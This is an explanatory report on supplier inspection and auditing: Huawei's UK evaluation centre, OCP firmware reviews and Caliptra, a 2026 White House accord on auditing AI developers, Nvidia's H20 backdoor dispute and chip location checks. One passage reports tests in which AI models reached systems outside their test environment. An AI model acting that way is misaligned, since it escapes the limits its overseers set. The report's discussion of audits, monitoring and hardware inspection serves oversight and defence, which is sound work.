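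The auditor, Ernst & Young, repeatedly found no major concerns, but its remit excluded the quality of the technical work. It also noted that Huawei's UK chief executive set the managing director's bonus, which could influence how the centre behaved. The Oversight Board accepted this risk as reasonable in its 2016 report. The GCHQ team that received the centre's reports also let an encryption key expire, so the centre could not send them electronically for about four and a half months.

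### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The first report concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The centre then had 25 staff. In 2014 it completed five evaluations of single products and four of products working together in an operator's network. The Register (2015) complained that the report mainly described the centre as well run, with little detail about what it investigated.

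According to the 2016 report, which was more technical, Huawei's code had improved over five years but was still below good industry practice, and widely available scanning tools detected some of its faults. The Board nevertheless kept its favourable conclusion in that report and in its third annual report (2017).

By then the Board knew of two serious problems, described in its *Annual Report 2018*. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre in Banbury only part of the source code to inspect. When the company sent the code again, every new package contained more than before. Huawei also could not build a product twice from the same source and get a consistent result. In addition, security-critical software from another supplier would lose its existing long-term support in 2020, although many Huawei products that used it would stay in service longer.

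The Board therefore lowered its conclusion to "limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains that the phrase referred to the centre's ability to keep providing the evidence operators and officials needed to manage the risks. Britain's networks were no more vulnerable than the year before, and knowing about the defects helped operators plan better. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that now dealt with Huawei, expected new products to be harder to manage than the equipment its inspectors already knew.

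### What the inspectors found in 2018

In 2018 the centre had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. It also compared two major versions of a 4G base station's software, because Huawei had said the later one would include its improvements.

One test was how the software used OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network connections. OpenSSL often handles data from strangers, so developers need to update it whenever someone finds a flaw. This is easiest with a single copy. The 2019 report counted many more:

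| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Fragments | From 10 releases | Still present |

The reduction was substantial, but the later version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

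The inspectors also looked at how the software on one circuit board, which handled data from untrusted sources, copied data in memory. The standard function for this, `memcpy`, does not check whether the destination has enough room. If a program sets aside 100 bytes and an attacker sends 500, the other 400 overwrite whatever comes next, which can let the attacker take control. A safer version also takes the destination's size and does not copy more than fits. About 11 percent of the board's direct calls to copying functions like these were to unsafe versions, despite Huawei's own rules.

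Some calls that looked safe were unsafe. In one place, the code defined a function with a name beginning `SAFE_LIBRARY` that discarded the size of the destination and called ordinary `memcpy`. Another definition gave the length of the incoming data as the size of the destination, so the check compared that length with itself and always passed. The Board suggested that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

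The NCSC concluded that the defects came from poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. This conclusion covers only the defects the inspectors found, so it does not rule out a back door they missed. A deliberate flaw can also look like an ordinary mistake. A state might not even need a back door, since the NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the accidental flaws.

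Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve it. The Board called this a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities" and noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement. In 2016 the company had rejected a report from the centre about disorder in its build systems, but later work confirmed the problems were real and widespread.

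The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) says the Board's 2019 report strengthened the case of US officials who distrusted Huawei, even though it did not blame the Chinese state. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blog post, doubts the Board's description of the inspectors as "world-class", since good software engineers could earn more in industry. That rating came from the NCSC, which helped run the arrangement and had reason to defend it. Still, the detailed findings are good evidence that the inspectors could find serious faults, but weaker evidence that Huawei's products were worse than its rivals', because the Board published no comparable inspection of another supplier.

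### Was the inspected code the installed code?

Huawei compiled its source code in China into binaries, the files that machines run. The centre could read every line of the source and still not know whether it had produced the binaries in British networks. A check for binary equivalence was meant to settle this. The centre would compile the source itself and compare its binary with the one Huawei had released. A reproducible build requires the two to match byte for byte, but here the inspectors had to be satisfied only that they were equivalent.

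In 2017, Huawei and the centre worked on four products from different product lines and succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment. The Board hoped to cover all remaining products by mid-2020, but no British operator could install the first verified version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

The centre traced the difficulty to the way Huawei built its software:

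- The virtual machines used for builds were not clean at the start, and many contained old source code and leftovers from earlier builds.
- Some compilers could give different results from the same source, or changed their output according to settings on the machine.
- Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

An inspector who rebuilt a Huawei product and got a different binary could not easily tell whether the cause was tampering or a disorderly build process. Retraining an AI model raises the same problem, but Huawei's was easier to fix because good software engineering can make compilation repeatable. The centre and the NCSC agreed that redesigning the build process would be a better use of effort than continuing to match products one at a time.

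The matching continued anyway. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* says the centre had verified eight builds, and Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted this would last, because each match was still a special project, not a normal result of Huawei's build process.

The inspectors also had to repeat much of their work. In 2019 they analysed five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said all five versions belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on inspections in other countries.

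### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

The government knew about all these defects but still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply a limited part of Britain's 5G networks, outside their most sensitive functions. In July it reversed that decision, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and telling them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

US sanctions had changed the technical case in between. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips made abroad with American technology. Huawei could no longer rely on its usual chip supply, and the NCSC advised ministers that products redesigned around other parts would be harder to trust.

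According to the 2020 report, Huawei began replacing American components after the first sanctions, and the centre received some of the modified products towards the end of 2019. The centre expected to need more staff time and skill to examine hardware, which might limit how many products it could inspect and therefore how many Britain could use. It was also on the Entity List as part of Huawei UK, which delayed some purchases of testing tools.

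Huawei said the decision was about US trade policy, not security. The sequence of events partly supports this, since years of bad inspection reports had not led to a ban and a change in American policy did. The US government had also been pressing for a ban, and Telecoms Tech News (2019) describes the 2019 report as the centre's first since that pressure increased. But the technical argument also had substance. Britain's confidence in the older equipment came largely from knowing its faults in detail, and much of that knowledge would not have applied to redesigned products.

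The Board had no part in the decision and no power to tell operators what to buy. Ministers could use its reports to judge Huawei's engineering, but not to decide how far to trust China or how much to value good relations with Washington. The NCSC still considered inspection the best way to manage the risk, and saw the discovery of so many faults as a sign that inspection worked.

Inspection continued after the ban because much of the equipment was still in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes steady progress by Huawei on particular faults but "no overall improvement" in the quality of its products. A contractual matter had also limited which products the NCSC could choose for the centre to analyse. The Board objected, but the restriction shows how much the inspectors still depended on Huawei's cooperation.

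### Inspecting an AI supplier the same way

The terms of access could carry over to AI with few changes. A developer could pay for a secure site and employ vetted inspectors, who could then see confidential code without the developer having to hand it to a government. The centre also had a useful rule for reporting faults. It normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but could delay giving Huawei the full details if a flaw was of national significance, as it did in 2019.

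Inspectors could also borrow the NCSC's method of checking how a supplier works. In 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components at its Shanghai site. The NCSC then picked one component, OpenSSL, and had engineers search the live development database for it. The search showed that Huawei allowed an unmanageable number of versions. An inspector at an AI developer could choose a dataset, ask staff to find every model trained on it, and watch them search.

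The centre's methods would work best on the firmware and other software of an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI. Inspectors could read the source code, build it and compare the result with what the supplier ships. They cannot check the silicon by compiling the chip's design and comparing hashes, so they would need to examine physical samples, and a clean sample would not prove that the next chip was the same.

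Inspectors could review the code that trains and runs an AI model much as the centre reviewed Huawei's, but they could not read the model's weights in the same way. Instead of checking binary equivalence, they would repeat the training, as Gensyn's scheme allows for a small model, or repeat the quantization if the model is a compressed copy.

Hosted models would also change too quickly for the centre's timetable. The NCSC wanted every relevant Huawei product evaluated at least once every two years, but a host can replace a model overnight. Inspectors would need something like remote attestation to confirm that customers were still using the version the centre had examined. They would also need enough staff to examine the next version. The centre struggled to recruit even for its slower schedule. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications, made 12 offers and gained eight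 new employees.

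## Outside reviewers for data-centre firmware and for AI developers

Huawei's inspection centre examined one supplier's products for one country. A cloud company buys processors, drives and network cards from many suppliers, and each part comes with its own firmware. Some cloud companies already had outsiders audit that firmware, but Microsoft notes that usually only the company that arranged an audit got any assurance from it. In 2023 Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, to start the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), a programme in which one review can serve every buyer.

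In September 2026 six AI companies promised the White House that they too would hire outside auditors, who would assess the safety controls on their models. Their agreement has far fewer rules about who the auditors are and how they work.

### What a firmware review covers

Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson of NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers, describe the process in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (2025). The review starts with a threat model, a document that sets out who might attack the device, how they could reach it and what they would want. If the manufacturer has no threat model, the reviewer writes one. The manufacturer hands over design documents and circuit diagrams, and makes its engineers available for questions.

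The review itself can have up to three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

- Scope 1 is a search of the source code for weaknesses, including built-in passwords, leftover debugging access and ways around secure boot, in which a device checks its firmware's signature before running it.
- Scope 2 covers the boundaries between parts of a device. In one product, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, which would have let an attacker use one to exploit the other.
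- Scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip at the right moment so that it skips a check. NCC Group needed only a short time to show that such an attack on one device's secure boot was plausible.

Different parts of one chip can have different scopes. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) gives the example of a processor that needs Scope 3 for the part holding a long-lived secret key and Scope 2 for its ordinary cores. Buyers have to check a report's scope because a Scope 1 review, for example, does not cover physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

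The reviewer writes a detailed report for the manufacturer, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and a short, machine-readable one for the public, which the reviewer digitally signs. The public report identifies the device, the firmware version and the firmware's hash, and lists vulnerabilities, each with a severity score and a brief summary.

A server that supports remote attestation can report a hash of the firmware it is running, and a buyer can look for a short report with the same hash to check whether that firmware was reviewed. Each report covers only one version, so the framework requires a review of every production version. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a reviewer's sales page, predicts that follow-up reviews will need 75 to 90 percent less code-reading than the first.

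As with Huawei, the installed firmware may not have been built from the source code that the reviewer read. The framework document does not require the reviewer to compile the source and compare the result with the hashed file.

Manufacturers had published at least four short reports by the end of 2024. One covers the threat model for a drive from the chipmaker SK hynix, and another covers Caliptra, an open design for a security component. According to AMI, the other two cover its own products, one for starting a server and one for managing it remotely. None of these reports is specific to AI, but Microsoft presented a prototype short report on an AI accelerator, AMD's Instinct MI300X.

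### Caliptra, a shared root of trust

A firmware review has little use if the chip can misreport which firmware it is running. Each chipmaker used to design its own component for measuring firmware, and outsiders could rarely examine it. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia released Caliptra, an open design that any manufacturer can build into a processor, accelerator or drive. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes Caliptra as a root of trust that produces cryptographic proof of a machine's hardware protections.

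When the chip powers up, Caliptra first runs code that is permanently fixed in the hardware. That code starts a small program, which loads Caliptra's main firmware. Caliptra keeps measurements in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each new measurement changes the register as follows:

new value = *H*(old value, measurement),

where *H* is a hash function. If a chip loads a program with hash *a* and then one with hash *b*, a register that began at zero ends at *H*(*H*(0, *a*), *b*). Suppose the second program is malicious. The chip records its hash before running it, and the program can then only add further measurements. To hide, it would have to find measurements that bring the register to the value a clean program would have left, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

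The malicious program can't forge the signed report either. According to a Hot Chips (2023) presentation on the design, firmware has no access to the secret keys. It can have the hardware sign the registers, but it cannot choose the key or change the values.

Caliptra's specification, circuit description and firmware are all public, but publishing a design doesn't guarantee that someone will find its flaws. Almost a year after Caliptra's release, two NCC Group consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing it under S.A.F.E. (NCC Group, 2023). They found 26 vulnerabilities, even though four of the industry's most experienced companies had started the project. The Caliptra team had fixed everything in the report by 13 October, including one problem found during the retest.

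A buyer still cannot confirm that a finished chip follows the published design. Manufacturers may also change Caliptra before using it, according to Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon*, so the version in a given chip may differ from the one NCC Group examined.

### What the six companies promised

By September 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI business of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

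The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and the company ensures that the model does not break into other systems.
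2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people doing all this and ensures that the company acts on them.

None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. The administration's AI task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

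The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. As Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee.

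The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the new controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the December statement describes auditors who monitor model safety. An auditor could assess controls largely by reading records and interviewing staff, but monitoring model safety would require regular access to the models. A company that prefers the narrower interpretation may never offer that access.

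### Who chooses, who pays and who finds out

| Question | S.A.F.E. | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | The manufacturer, from an approved list | Each company, with no approved list |
| Who pays? | Normally the manufacturer, which hires the reviewer | The company that hires the auditor |
| Who sets the scope? | The manufacturer and reviewer, starting from published review areas | The company and auditor, within the general aim of assessing the controls |
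| What do outsiders see? | A signed short report, if the manufacturer wants one | Nothing guaranteed; the auditor reports to a board committee |
| What happens on failure? | There is no pass or fail, and buyers decide whether to accept the product | The company fixes the problem under its board's supervision, with no stated penalty |

Under both schemes, reviewers depend on the companies they review for income. S.A.F.E. limits the risk this creates by controlling who can be a reviewer. A technical committee evaluates each applicant, giving most weight to sample reports. New reviewers have a one-year probation, and later approvals last one to three years. The committee can remove a reviewer who loses control of a signing key or endorses firmware with a built-in password. Reviewers may not be controlled by a company they audit or have ties to a firm that sells vulnerabilities.

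Manufacturers still control much of what buyers learn. Kondziela and colleagues say that nothing from a review becomes public unless the manufacturer asks for it. A buyer who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the review went badly or never took place. The manufacturer can also keep a serious flaw out of the short report while working on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. But a reviewer can refuse to issue a short report if the manufacturer has not provided enough information.

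Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* claims that the OCP's public standards and audit results make a product's security visible instead of "hidden behind NDAs". The article overstates this, since the detailed report normally stays under an NDA, and it also promotes one company's review service. But even a short list of known flaws tied to an exact firmware version is more than most buyers of AI services get, and the accord does not require the companies to publish anything comparable.

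### Who approves the auditors

Avani Desai, head of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may do an assessment, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai describes a firm that assesses safety controls it helped a developer design. Another firm might agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the largest risks, then issue a favourable report that customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Either assessment would fulfil the developer's promise to the White House.

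Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain from rules that kept out unaccredited firms. That is a reason to look carefully at Desai's remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of the auditors' work. It does not weaken the observation that the accord's four layers include no test of an auditor's competence or independence.

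Researchers had made similar proposals months before the accord. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. They also want standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the subject too.

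They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an audit's conclusions depend on information from the company:

| Level | What it involves | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; relies more on what the company provides and mainly covers particular systems | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
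| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The accord does not set a level for audits. Two signatories could both hire external auditors, one for an audit at AAL-2 and the other for an audit based on little more than the company's own summaries. A customer choosing between them would need to know what each auditor saw, because the fact that an audit took place would be almost useless on its own.

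AAL-2 would be demanding, since auditors at the higher levels might need access to a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company uses its computers, and staff who will answer questions. The proposal also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the accidents that led to the accord happened during testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. In S.A.F.E., findings lapse automatically because they are tied to a hash of the firmware, but there is no equivalent hash for a company's safety practices.

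The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes US state laws passed in 2026 that address some of these gaps. The coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, advised or testified on several of them. Illinois requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing results. California's new laws address who may be an auditor. One sets up working groups to write standards, and another bans anyone not on a new state registry from conducting AI audits. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

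Illinois has therefore created a duty to hire auditors before California has worked out how to judge them. A registry can help a state remove a bad auditor, but being listed will not be evidence of skill until the standards exist. The coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as an example of how fraud can destroy an auditor. But the risk to its reputation did not prevent the firm's failure at Enron, which is one reason to inspect auditors before a scandal.

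### When companies write the standard together

Few governments employ enough people who can review a chip's firmware, let alone design its root of trust. The companies that make and buy the hardware have such people, and in a shared programme they work on one set of documents. This also costs less, because a manufacturer can use a single S.A.F.E. report with all its customers, whereas Britain's inspectors had to repeat work for different operators. Buyers in any country can also get a report on a South Korean company's drive without an agreement between governments.

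But the people with the expertise often have a stake in the result. IOActive, one of the first three approved reviewers, helped write the requirements for reviewers. Atredis Partners, another of the three, helped develop the review method. Both firms therefore helped set the standard they had to meet, although their experience presumably improved the requirements and the method.

Caliptra raises a similar concern. Anyone can contribute to the design or attend meetings, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) shows that only the four founding companies sit on the technical committee, which settles major issues by a three-quarters vote. Intel was not among the developers when they finished the specification, because it was promoting its own technology.

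The OCP has since made Caliptra its preferred root of trust in S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a set of security requirements it published in January 2026. A rival may have to explain why its component is as good. This would be more worrying if Caliptra were proprietary, but the rival can use it for free and anyone can inspect it for faults.

Members may also avoid setting a firm standard. For more than two years, S.A.F.E. did not specify what a secure device must have. S.O.L.I.D. now sets such requirements. Accelerators, for example, must use firmware signatures designed to resist quantum computers and must block the installation of outdated firmware. A device that falls short can still be acceptable if the reviewer explains why it remains secure. This flexibility is sensible for unusual products, but it gives manufacturers room to argue for exceptions with the reviewers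 they are paying.

A device can meet every S.O.L.I.D. requirement and still be unsafe. S.O.L.I.D. calls for memory that supports hardware encryption, but the TEE.fail attack worked on processors that encrypt their memory.

The accord gives its members even more control over the standard. Each company writes its own minimum standards for January, and the six have agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. They know better than anyone how their models fail, but they also compete to release models quickly, so they have a reason to agree on controls that will not delay releases.

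Voluntary schemes work best when someone with power over the supplier insists on them. Microsoft signs other companies' start-up software so that many computers will accept it, and according to IOActive it requires audits at most 12 months apart for that signature. Large cloud companies could similarly refuse to buy accelerators without a published audit report.

The six AI companies face no comparable demand under the accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter terms for uses such as health and defence. This requirement could also apply to developers that never signed the accord, including foreign ones such as DeepSeek and Mistral, if they wanted to sell to the government.

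## Nvidia's H20 chip and the accusation of a back door

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. Outsiders could not tell from these statements who was right. The dispute also entered the debate in Washington over the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on whether exported AI chips had been smuggled to countries such as China.

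### The charge and the denial

The CAC's two grounds, according to TRT World (2025), were that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator did not name the experts or describe a test, a circuit or a command. It told Nvidia to supply an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

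The lawmakers' proposal for a law on tracking is weak evidence of a back door, because they would have had less reason to propose it if every H20 already reported its location to the US government. The experts' claim that the technology is "mature" may mean only that Nvidia could add tracking and remote shutdown if it chose to. Their claim would be stronger evidence if they had located a chip or switched one off in front of witnesses.

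Later events fit that reading. In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately called the Act's safeguards feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 Nvidia had also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. The tool is not a back door, because customers run it knowingly, but it shows that a chip can be located without a secret circuit.

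The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted its block on H20 sales to China, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator may therefore have had commercial or diplomatic motives, but the charge could still be true.

Nvidia denied the charge the same day and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in early August. Its author was David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber argues that a kill switch, a control that disables a chip remotely, would be "a gift to hackers". He cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access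 undermined users' confidence.

These are good arguments against building a back door, but they are not evidence that the H20 lacks one. Reber's denial is a supplier's claim about its own product. He lists "independent validation" as a requirement of product security, yet cites no outside review of the H20.

By December 2026, the argument about sales had moved on to more powerful chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington was allowing Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, while Congress was close to banning sales of the newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

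### Evidence that could have settled the matter

The CAC could have proved most of its charge with a single demonstration. It could have put an H20 on a network it controlled, sent the command that located the chip or shut it down, and published the command with a recording of the traffic. A laboratory in another country could then have repeated the test on its own H20. The test would have shown that the function existed, but not that Nvidia had intended it, because a remote shutdown might exploit an accidental flaw like the ones that British officials blamed on Huawei's poor engineering.

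Nvidia's denial is harder to prove. If an H20 sends no unexplained traffic for a year, it probably doesn't report its location routinely, but it could still have a dormant function with a trigger that the testers don't know. Chinese officials would have learned more from an arrangement like Huawei's with Britain, because inspectors could have checked the H20's firmware against its source code. Remote attestation could have helped confirm that other chips ran the same firmware version, although it depends on keys that Nvidia certifies.

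Even then, Nvidia could add a function in a later update, so the inspectors would have to review every new version.

Operators can reduce the risk without knowing whether the H20 has a back door. A remote command has to reach the chip, so keeping the chips on a network with no outside connection would block most attempts to locate them or switch them off. It would not stop a function that acts on a timer or arrives inside an update.

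### Comparing a chip with its design

A back door could also be in the silicon, where no firmware review would find it. To look for one, inspectors open the chip's package, remove material until the structures inside are visible, and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the design files sent to the factory. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on chips from four manufacturing generations. One team introduced small changes to simulate sabotage, and the other looked for them.

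The main difficulty in applying this method to the H20 is that the CAC's accusation concerned Nvidia, which designed the chip. Comparing images with design files can expose a factory that departed from the design, but if Nvidia had included a shutdown circuit, it would appear in both. The inspectors would therefore have to work out what the whole design does. Even a published design can contain a weakness that looks like an ordinary choice, as critics suspected of the Dual_EC random number standard.

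Nvidia would also have to give its design files, which are among its most valuable secrets, to a regulator in a country with rival chipmakers. Without the files, inspectors could compare several H20s with one another, which might reveal a chip that differed from the rest but not a hidden circuit built into all of them.

False alarms matter more as chips contain more structures. Suppose the software wrongly flags one structure in a million. On a chip with 10 billion structures, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, and an inspector who took a minute to dismiss each one would need about four working weeks. Smaller structures are also harder to photograph clearly, so a good result on an older generation of chips doesn't guarantee the same result on a current AI chip.

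This kind of inspection also destroys the chip, so inspected units cannot be installed. How much a sample reveals about the other chips depends on how the attacker works. A change to the factory's masks, the patterns that shape each layer, affects every chip made from them, so one specimen may be enough. An attacker who swaps a few chips during delivery is much harder to catch. By the sampling formula for quantized files, if the attacker has altered 1 percent of the chips, inspectors who destroy 300 chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the attacker has altered only 10 in a shipment of 100,000, perhaps the ones going to a particular ministry, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

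Infrared inspection can leave a chip intact because silicon lets some infrared light through. But the light's wavelength is about a thousandth of a millimetre, far larger than a modern transistor. Inspectors could use it to check the chip's general layout and notice a crude substitute, but not to verify each transistor.

Attackers may also be able to sabotage a chip without changing its visible layout. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) concerns sabotage through standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers assemble into a chip. If an altered cell looks the same as a genuine one under the microscope, comparing even very sharp images cannot expose it.

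### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) with seven colleagues from both parties, about eleven weeks before the CAC's summons. The bill gained urgency in March 2026 after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0.

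In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that the department names. It could take several forms:

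- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements from a US company, or another body the department considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for;
- a check of the chip's location by signal delay, using a server in a known place;
- any other method that gives the department enough confidence.

The department could therefore satisfy the law without putting anything new in a chip. It could also settle for weak evidence. Under the second option, a US cloud company could vouch for chips it operates itself if it showed that it kept them under continuous and secure control. Inspections might not provide much stronger evidence. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for periodic inspections, not surprise ones. An operator who knew the date could bring in missing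 chips or remove incriminating equipment beforehand.

Rehman also objects that the committee doubled the main deadline from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, though it would not have to require any.

The cost to chipmakers is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that answering the department's requests for information would cost less than $214 million a year, which is a legal threshold rather than a forecast. This estimate excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because the law treats them as a condition of an export licence.

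On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says the text takes language from the Chip Security Act, though negotiators may have changed details of Huizenga's June version. The bill was not yet law as of 9 December, but Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

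### Checking a location by signal delay

The third option relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

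*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. In optical fibre, light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the limit falls to about 1,000 kilometres. This shorter limit holds only if the whole route is fibre, because radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light in empty space. A smuggler with a chain of radio links could therefore answer in time from more than 1,000 kilometres away.

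The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 8, so at light speed the chip can be at most 1,200 kilometres away. But if the smuggler finds a way to sign faster than the server assumes, the chip could be up to 300 kilometres beyond that limit, so a cautious checker would count the full 10 milliseconds as travel time.

The server's location determines how useful the result is. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, because even the island of Hainan, off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The same response time to a server in Hanoi would prove little, since the Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres away. The response would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

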